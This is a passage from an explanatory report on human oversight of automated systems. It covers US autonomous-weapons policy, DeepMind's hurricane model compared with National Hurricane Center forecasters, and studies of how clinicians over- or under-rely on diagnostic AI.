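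Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose spreading human control over the whole process. They define meaningful involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's outputs, either at the moment of decision or through the system's design. They recommend mandatory human checkpoints when a conflict could escalate, and decision logs that others can audit. They also warn that software may narrow the options before any person sees them. A log would therefore have to record the options the software discarded as well as the one the commander chose.

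### US policy and proposals for a treaty

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." The revised *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) does not ban such weapons. It requires rigorous testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser phrase than "meaningful human control". It excludes systems that are not weapons, so a program that only recommends targets may fall outside it, even if people almost always accept its recommendations.

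On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the 90-day review and the continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. In a letter a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His first question was how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports new deadlines for that work.

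A Senate committee has tried to make "appropriate" more definite. Its draft defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each target, which would make targeting decisions easier to trace. The draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not for choosing nuclear targets. It also urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

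Many states want binding international limits instead of policies that each country can revise. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed three in 2021: a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, a ban on those that target people, and restrictions on the targets, place, duration and scale of use for the rest, with human supervision. In 2023 its president and the UN Secretary-General asked states to agree on a treaty by 2026. Patriot would probably remain legal under such rules, because its intended targets are missiles and military aircraft. The restrictions on place and duration might still have protected the Tornado, for example by preventing Patriot from firing on the basis of automatic classification alone at aircraft on a known return route.

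Opponents of a ban argue that machines may make fewer unlawful or mistaken attacks than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made this case in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A robot does not feel fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is identified. It can also combine more sensors than a soldier can. Arkin cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians. People also often misidentify targets. In the third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board studied, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

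People can accept all of this and still defend human judgment. Ramos (2026) defends it in *We Shot the Wrong People* by looking back on a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan. The two sides disagree partly about which mistakes matter. Removing anger from the decision could prevent a massacre, but it would not correct an outdated database. Arkin's point about self-protection also applies much better to an unmanned robot than to Patriot, which fired on the Tornado because the aircraft appeared to threaten the battery's operators.

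A soldier's misjudgment usually affects one patrol, while a bad classification rule can affect every battery that uses the software. But engineers can correct the rule everywhere at once if they learn about the mistake. A fair comparison would need error rates for soldiers, machines and the two working together, in similar conditions and with the same information. The Senate committee's draft would require the Pentagon to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply the data on machines.

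## Hurricane forecasters and an AI model that beats them

Every year, the US National Hurricane Center publishes error rates for its forecasters and computer models on the same storms. Such comparisons are hard to find in war. The forecasters predict each storm's path and strength every six hours, and after the season the Center checks their forecasts and the models' against what the storms did. In 2025, an AI model from Google DeepMind predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than the forecasters at most lead times, even though the forecasters could usually see its predictions before publishing their own.

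### How the Center makes a forecast

An official forecast gives the position of a storm's centre and its strongest sustained wind at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. Forecasters who start from the situation at 12:00 have to publish by 15:00, but the main American physics-based model doesn't finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). They therefore use its 06:00 run, which a program shifts so that the predicted path starts from the storm's actual position at 12:00.

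Forecasters compare many such predictions and also use consensus models, which combine them. The simplest consensus models average the predictions, while one called HCCA gives more weight to models that have done well and corrects their usual biases. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as accurate as the best consensus models.

A physics-based model solves the equations that govern the atmosphere, which takes hours on a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), Google trained its model on global weather data since 1940 and on the recorded tracks and strengths of past hurricanes. The trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on a laptop, so Google can run it up to 1,000 times with slight variations.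 The Center scores the average of the runs.

The AI model still depends on physics-based models. Its forecasts start from the European weather centre's estimate of the current atmosphere, which comes from a physics-based system, and much of its training data came from similar systems.

### Track error, skill and the results for 2025

Track error is the distance between the predicted position of a storm's centre and its actual position, which specialists work out after the storm. Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the Center also calculates skill:

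skill (%) = 100 × (*e*_b − *e*_f) ÷ *e*_b.

Here *e*_f is the forecast's error and *e*_b is the error of a simple baseline. For tracks, the baseline is based on the storm's recent motion and how past storms moved, without using the current state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average and the baseline by 190.6, which gives a skill of 72%. A forecast with negative skill is worse than the baseline. The same formula applies to wind speed, with errors in knots and a similar baseline.

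The table gives the average track errors for 2025 in nautical miles. Within each ocean, it compares the forecasters and the DeepMind model on the same set of forecasts, so the official figures differ slightly from those for the whole season.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
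| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 34.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 46.7 | 42.0 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the model's errors were slightly smaller than those of the official forecasts at 12 hours and 15% to 18% smaller from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues say the model "slightly" outperformed the forecasts over this whole range, which understates the difference from 24 hours on. In the eastern Pacific, the model was about as accurate as the forecasters for the first 36 hours and clearly better from 48 hours on, with errors 27% smaller at 96 hours.

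The long-range figures come from few cases. The Atlantic comparison includes only 59 five-day forecasts, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors, so the forecasters' small lead at five days could easily be due to chance.

### The 2026 season

The model's lead seems to have lasted. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. In those results, the DeepMind model beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. It was about as accurate as the official forecasts on wind speed, where HCCA did best.

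Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the model was still ahead in forecasting storm tracks in both oceans in mid-October. The Center published its 2025 results at the end of March 2026, so its full results for 2026 will probably not appear before spring 2027. Those results will provide little evidence about strong Atlantic storms, because NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only one hurricane among the ten named storms there. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, including ten hurricanes, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).

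### What the comparison measures

The forecasters behind these numbers had AI models to work with, because the Center began using them in its live forecasts in 2025. It scores only model output that can reach forecasters before their deadline, so a forecaster could have copied the DeepMind track every time, except when the output was late or missing. In the Atlantic, that would have reduced the average error by about 8 nautical miles at two days and 15 at three days.

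The official forecasts might well have been worse without the model, since forecasters used it as one of their sources. Forecasters also had good reason to be cautious in the model's first season, because it did not yet have the track record that would justify deferring to it.

That reason had weakened by 2026, but the Center still blends its best models. Blending can help because AI and physics-based models tend to make different errors. The earlier rule for averaging two estimates shows how different the errors need to be. For three-day forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season, giving HCCA some weight alongside the DeepMind model could have improved accuracy only if their errors had a correlation below roughly 0.76.

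### Accuracy against consistency

Forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy for continuity. A model's predicted track can swing one way and back within 12 hours, but a large evacuation is slow to organise and expensive to reverse, so forecasters prefer to move the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. In Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the Center's director, Michael Brennan, says human forecasters provide a lot of this continuity.

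A hypothetical example shows how updating a forecast gradually can do harm. Six model runs, six hours apart, predict how many miles east of a port a storm will land. The forecaster starts with the first prediction and then moves a third of the way towards each new one.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 60 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Forecaster | 0 | 20 | 17 | 34 | 36 | 51 |

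Suppose the storm lands 80 miles east of the port. The model is off by 37 miles on average and the forecaster by 54. A town that evacuates when the predicted landfall is more than 50 miles east would get its first signal from the model's second run, but the next four runs would each reverse the advice. The forecaster would give the signal once, 24 hours later.

If the storm lands 40 miles east instead, the forecaster's average error is 17 miles and the model's is 27. In that case, most of the model's movement was noise, so changing the forecast gradually made it both more accurate and more consistent. Gradual changes reduce a forecaster's accuracy only when the storm's expected path really is changing.

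A computer could also move the forecast a third of the way towards each new run, so keeping a forecast steady does not require a person. A person adds something only if they are better than a fixed rule at recognising which shifts are real. From 2023 to 2025, the official four- and five-day track forecasts changed less between updates than those of the five models that Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with, which did not include the DeepMind model.

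Hurricane Lowell passed close to the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026. In the last 72 hours before its closest approach, the expected track moved well to the east, putting those islands at risk of a direct hit. The DeepMind model had much smaller track errors overall than the official forecast. But its predictions for the time of closest approach jumped around before settling on the eastward shift, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Local 10 reports that Franklin thought the official forecast had "homed in" on the track faster and had been more consistent about the timing.

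Both results can be true because the average error covers every forecast for Lowell, including positions far out at sea, while emergency managers in Hawaii needed to know where the storm would be when it passed them. A model can have a lower average error and still be harder to use for the decision that matters most.

Hurricane Isaias, a month later, shows why it would be a mistake to generalise from Lowell. Physics-based models first predicted that Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, which it did. HurriLab, a weather technology company, found that three days ahead the model had predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. A forecaster who waited to see whether the AI model would change its prediction would only have lost time.

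### Storms that strengthen quickly

Forecasters have a better record on rapid intensification, which means that a storm's strongest winds increase by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. It is dangerous because people may have prepared for a much weaker storm. The Center measures these forecasts with a critical success index:

index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms).

If forecasters catch five of ten episodes and raise three false alarms, the index is 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.38. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) report in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that in the 2025 Atlantic season, the official forecasts caught a larger share of the episodes than any model available at the time and had the highest index.

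The test covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it would leave out any false alarm about a storm that never did. This favours anyone inclined to predict strengthening. The forecasters also succeeded partly because of models. According to the preview, AI models and better regional hurricane models gave forecasters the confidence to predict faster strengthening.

The most impressive case was Hurricane Melissa, which was a tropical storm with winds of 40 knots five days before it struck Jamaica in October 2025. The Center predicted then that its winds would reach 125 knots, and they were 160 knots at landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* reports that the official wind forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than those of every model up to four days ahead. The DeepMind model predicted the storm's track as well as the official forecast did, or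 slightly better. The best available forecast would therefore have combined the model's track with the forecasters' wind speeds.

### Trusting a model on one variable at a time

Over 2025 as a whole, the DeepMind model was about as accurate as the official forecasts on wind speed in the Atlantic, but less accurate at every range in the eastern Pacific. For forecasts 60 hours ahead there, its average error was 12.8 knots and the forecasters' was 10.1, although its track forecasts at that range were better than theirs.

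The European weather centre's AI model is a more extreme example, with smaller track errors than the official forecasts across the Atlantic and Pacific in 2025 but no skill at predicting wind speed. Local 10 attributes this lack of skill largely to the model's training data, which are too coarse to capture a hurricane's strongest winds. Training a model to minimise its average error on such data also tends to make the hurricanes it predicts weaken too quickly. Google avoided the problem by adding the recorded wind speeds of past hurricanes to its training data.

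In August 2026, the European centre introduced a correction that cut the wind error to about a third when its developers tested it on 2025 storms. The correction applied only to the model's single main forecast, not to the sets of varied runs that forecasters prefer.

Physics-based models can be just as uneven. In the eastern Pacific in 2025, the European centre's physics-based model had a 48-hour track error of 54.0 nautical miles, compared with 149.0 for the baseline, a skill of 64%. Its 48-hour wind error was 18.6 knots, compared with 16.8 for the baseline, a skill of −11%. A forecaster who trusted the model's wind forecasts because its track forecasts were good would have done better with the baseline.

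A model's performance also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Among systems that estimate the chance of rapid intensification, Google's was the best two to three days ahead in 2025 but did poorly at shorter ranges. Lange's first reason not to defer to a system is that a question lies outside the area in which people have tested it. Given these differences, "area" needs a narrow definition. For a hurricane model, it might be as specific as tracks in the eastern Pacific two to five days ahead.

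Hurricanes weaken over land, so forecasters cannot always combine a track from one source with a wind forecast from another without adjusting them. If they move the track from open water to the mountains of Cuba, a wind forecast that assumed open water no longer makes sense, and a person or a program has to reconcile the two.

### What forecasters' written discussions add

With each forecast, the Center publishes a short discussion in which the forecasters explain their reasoning and how uncertain they are. In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions*, Azizi, Tam and colleagues (2026) tested whether these discussions help a computer predict changes in a storm's wind speed. They used data on 637 storms from 2002 to 2023 and began with 13 measurements of each storm and its surroundings. Adding the discussions reduced the average error of 24-hour wind forecasts for storms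 in 2022 and 2023 from 9.89 to 8.90 knots, or by 10%. The discussions alone were about as useful as the 13 measurements.

This resembles the earlier study of pathologists, whose ratings became more useful when a formula combined them. But it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the forecasters' judgment, because the discussions also summarise observations and model forecasts that were not among the 13 measurements. The discussions came out at least three hours after the time of the other data, so they could include newer information. Azizi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a test of live forecasting. The storms they studied predate the Center's use of the DeepMind model, so the study cannot show whether the discussions would improve that model's forecasts.

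### Whether the model could replace the forecasters

Wallace Hogsett, then the Center's science officer, gave its answer, "a resounding 'no'", in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. He also said that the official forecast was the most skilful and consistent one, "surpassing any individual model forecast". For tracks in 2025, the Center's results contradict this at most ranges in both oceans, but his claim fits the results for rapid intensification much better. Hogsett has since left to found HurriLab. After Isaias, he said that forecasting skill seemed to be making a big jump.

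He argued against replacing forecasters because experts have to test new models, make sense of disagreements between models and explain the danger to the public. This argument does not depend on whether forecasters or models have the smaller track error. Brennan also stresses explaining what hazards a forecast means for people.

People also improve the data that the models use. When Hurricanes Humberto and Imelda came close together in 2025, Imelda's track forecast was very uncertain, so a research aircraft flew around both storms on the same flight for the first time to collect more observations. Comparisons of track errors don't measure this work, which could all continue if the Center published the DeepMind model's track unchanged.

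The Center could test whether adjusting the track by hand is still worthwhile. It could have a program smooth the DeepMind model's track from one run to the next, then compare the result with the official track for accuracy and consistency. If the smoothed track were more accurate and just as consistent, forecasters could use it unchanged in most cases and spend more of their three hours on wind speed and warnings.

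## Doctors who see an AI's answer before deciding

A hurricane forecaster finds out within days whether a storm followed the model's track or the official one, but a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray may never find out whether the AI's reading or their own was right. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only when they already suspect something. Regulators still rely on the doctor to catch an AI's mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output before it is used, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Radiology products made up about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI devices cleared in the United States by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine.

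Experimental results seem to conflict on how well it works to show doctors an AI's answer before they decide. In some experiments, doctors made too little use of an AI that was better than they were, and in others they followed an AI that was wrong.

### A better AI that did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimates, or both. They gave the probability that each condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

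The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each condition it looked for. Agarwal and colleagues judged everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had the clinical history as well as the X-ray.

By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Combining its estimates with the radiologists' in the best possible way would have raised the AUC to 0.88. But showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's and spent about 4% longer on each patient. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

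The average combined gains and losses. Compared with having no AI, radiologists were more accurate when the AI's estimate strongly indicated that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. Extra information should not, on average, hurt someone who weighs it correctly, so the radiologists must have been weighing it incorrectly.

### Counting the same shadow twice

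Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes, which they called automation neglect and signal dependence neglect. Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's evidence as independent when both judgments come partly from the same X-ray. In simplified form, their model is

odds with the AI = odds without it × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*b*.

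As in the targeting example, strength is how many times more likely the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. A *b* of 1 means giving independent evidence its full weight. The radiologists' answers fitted a *b* of about 0.26 and a weight of 0.87 on their own evidence.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow thinks there is a 30% chance that this patient has it. Suppose also that the AI has already taken account of everything the radiologist noticed, so its estimate is the right answer. With *b* at 0.26 and the radiologist's own evidence at full weight, the results are:

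| AI's estimate, which is correct | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 38% |
| 1% | 30% | 19% |

When the AI also gives 30%, its estimate is based on the same shadow and adds nothing, but the radiologist treats it as further evidence and moves away from the right answer. When the AI gives 1%, the radiologist moves in the right direction but not nearly far enough. This matches the experiment, in which confident AI predictions helped and uncertain ones did harm.

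The balance between these mistakes may depend on the job. Alex Moehring, one of the economists behind the radiology experiment, also studied fact-checkers, who sometimes overrode an AI that rated a statement 95% likely to be true. He says in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025) that the fact-checkers mainly overestimated their own information, while the radiologists judged their own information about right but neglected the AI's.

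### Why Agarwal and colleagues would divide the cases

If doctors are bad at combining an AI's judgment with their own, a hospital could avoid asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate who should decide each case, given the AI's estimate, the cost of a radiologist's time (about $10 per patient) and the cost of a missed diagnosis. They gave detailed results for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung.

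When a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. When it cost enough, radiologists decided about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's answer. The most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors than radiologists working alone and saved about $5 of radiologists' time per patient. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the AI's answer.

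This result is a calculation, and the experiment did not test it in a working clinic. It treats one condition at a time, but a radiologist who still has to check an X-ray for broken ribs saves little time when the AI has ruled out a cloudy lung. Radiologists might also read scans differently if they knew they were getting only cases that were difficult for the AI. The AI dates from 2019, and a better one would change which cases should go to the AI and which to radiologists. The argument for dividing cases is strongest where the AI can confidently clear a whole scan, but whether it should do so without a doctor's review is a separate question.

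### Experts who changed right answers to wrong ones

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI at least two weeks later. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because most of the images came from collections it had not been trained on.

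Seeing the AI's answer reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But some genetic tests need tissue with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was correctly above or below that threshold. Experts moved their estimates across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

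Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates that the experts made with the AI. That total includes estimates where the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong, so wrong advice must have overturned a higher share of the correct judgments that it contradicted.

Some of the 38 may also have nothing to do with the AI. An expert who says 26% one week might say 24% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often that happens. The experts' final estimates depended almost as much on the AI's answer as on their own first answer, which is better evidence of its influence. The countdown increased that influence and raised the average error in harmful switches from 19 to 28 percentage points, but it did not make those switches more common.

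### Doctors who did not learn from their patients

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they were practising physicians. Each doctor decided whether to give an experimental drug to 60 fictional patients with an invented disease, and learned straight away whether each patient had recovered, which the pathologists in the earlier experiment never found out. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the rest as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

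In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Share treated, "high" label | Share treated, "low" label | Rating, "high" label | Rating, "low" label | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 89% | 56% | 70 | 51 | 50 |
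| Drug is useless | 78% | 37% | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The labels looked accurate because doctors followed them. In the first experiment, doctors gave the drug to more of the "high" patients, so about 65% of those patients should have recovered, compared with about 48% of the "low" ones. To see that the labels were meaningless, a doctor had to compare "high" and "low" patients who had all received the drug. In the second experiment, a doctor had to look at the untreated patients to discover that the drug was useless, and the average doctor left about 25 patients untreated.

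The doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no patient histories, so it was reasonable for them to start by trusting the AI. Many may also have assumed that somebody had already tested it, since the instructions left this out. That assumption is a weaker excuse for their final ratings, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, doctors who thought the AI was more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more, so asking doctors how much they trust a system may be a poor way to measure its effect on them.

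### Heart sounds and an AI that gradually failed

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that had supposedly been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally zero.

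The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people did before seeing its advice. Only six of the 48 said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and when asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed. In the last block, the sound and the picture of the heartbeat came from different recordings, which should have been another warning.

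A real system would rarely fail so completely or so fast, and doctors would normally know more about the patient. But the test was easy in some ways, because the participants were in a quiet room with good headphones and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

### How doctors can use an AI both too little and too much

The heart-sounds trial shows both problems in the same people. In the first block, participants would have been right 90% of the time if they had always accepted the AI's answer, but they were right only 81% of the time. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers. In the last block, they accepted 42% of its answers, all of them wrong. They made both mistakes because they could not reliably tell good advice from bad, and the AI's accuracy determined which mistake did more harm.

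Agarwal and colleagues' results show that a doctor can give an AI both too little and too much weight on a single scan. The radiologist who moved from 30% to 38% gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence deserves, but even that was too much because the AI had nothing new to add. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would improve their decisions when it is confident and worsen them when it is not.

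This also helps explain the results of the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which covered 106 experiments from 74 studies in medicine and many other fields. People with an AI did better than people alone. They were less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was the better judge, but more accurate than either alone when the person was. We would expect this if people give some weight to their own judgment in both cases.

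*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, reanalysed the same research and found that combinations did relatively better when people learned the right answers as they went along. The experiments with the useless drug suggest that such feedback has limits. Doctors got feedback after every patient, but the AI's labels influenced whom they treated and therefore what they could learn.

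### Making doctors answer first

One proposed remedy is cognitive forcing, which usually means making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and should keep the AI from shaping how they look at the evidence. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several forcing designs in 2021 with members of the public choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the ones that worked best.

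The results are less encouraging with specialists. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Making people less willing to change their minds protects them from bad advice but also makes them more likely to reject good advice.

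In the heart-sounds trial, half the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, and this did not help them overall. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that requiring an initial answer does harm, but Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to help most when the AI failed.

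Part of the explanation may be that the participants began to doubt themselves. Their confidence in their first answers fell during the trial, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Their doubt was reasonable given what they had been told. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are independent, the AI will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. Someone who believes the 96% figure should usually defer to the AI.

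The doctor should have questioned that figure because of how often they disagreed with the AI. They would expect to disagree on about two recordings in ten, but once the AI was always wrong, they would disagree on about eight. A hospital that recorded doctors' first answers could spot such a rise across thousands of patients without waiting to learn who was right. Having doctors answer first may therefore be more useful for monitoring the AI than for protecting doctors from its mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues also think that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions.

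### Explanations and displayed confidence

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing clinicians why an AI reached its answer helps them notice when its reasons are bad. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients had acute breathing problems. Without an AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI lowered this by 11.3 percentage points when it gave no explanation, and by 9.1 points when it highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. The 2.2-point difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

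The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also had explanations, including the cells the AI had detected, and still made their 38 harmful switches. The experiment did not compare screens with and without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped. In the 2025 reanalysis, explanations were associated with better results when people also learned the right answers, and with worse results when they did not. People may need to see an AI fail several times before they can recognise a bad explanation.

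Displaying the AI's confidence has a similar problem. The radiologists saw its exact probability for each condition, and the uncertain estimates still misled them. Moehring suggests training people to reason about such probabilities, or training the AI to look for things that people tend to miss, so that its evidence overlaps less with theirs. An AI trained this way might perform worse on its own but be more useful to a doctor. A simpler option would be to hide the uncertain estimates, though radiologists might then start to infer something from a missing estimate.

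### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

An AI that improves doctors' results could still leave them worse at working without it, an effect called deskilling. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because AI clearly helps there. In an analysis of 43 clinical trials cited by Knowable Magazine, doctors found more polyps with AI than without it.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, when working without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after.

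A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and the centres did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, a smaller share than they had found without it in the first. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

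Three months also seems a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp and searched less carefully without it, which might be easier to reverse. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then compare how both groups perform without it, with similar patients and workloads. It could also include doctors who make their own assessment before seeing the AI's, which Schlicker and colleagues think might preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes longer.

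### The legal risk of overruling an AI

Doctors also have to consider what happens if they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) brought research on this question back into the news in November, though the main experiment appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, 1,334 American adults in that experiment acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either lung cancer or bleeding in the brain. They then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

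| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist, brain bleed |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its alarms are false | 49% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of jurors similarly sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer, compared with 64% when it had missed it. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong also helped radiologists who had agreed with it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, the share siding against these radiologists fell from half to a third when jurors learned the AI's error rate for scans it had marked as clear.

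These people read a short scenario and did not hear from lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors. The AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist, so the experiment does not show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a false alarm. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes earlier experiments by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, which suggest that jurors are fairly sympathetic to doctors who accept an AI's advice.

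A doctor who thinks an alarm is false therefore has a personal reason to order another scan anyway. Rightly dismissing the alarm spares the patient an unnecessary test but goes unnoticed, while a wrongly dismissed alarm becomes evidence in court. Michael Bernstein, who led the *NEJM AI* experiment, worries that this will lead to more defensive medicine, with extra costs and anxiety for patients. It also weakens the doctor as a check on the AI, because fear of a lawsuit can make it hard to use the authority to challenge the AI's answers. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists that authority among four things a clinician needs for the job, along with knowledge of the system, time to assess its answers and a practical way to intervene.

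How a doctor works with the AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% sided against the radiologist when the radiologist had read the scan only after the AI flagged it, but 53% did when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Hospitals may adopt this double reading because it looks careful to a jury. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which did not make people more accurate in the heart-sounds trial, and it takes more of the radiologist's time.

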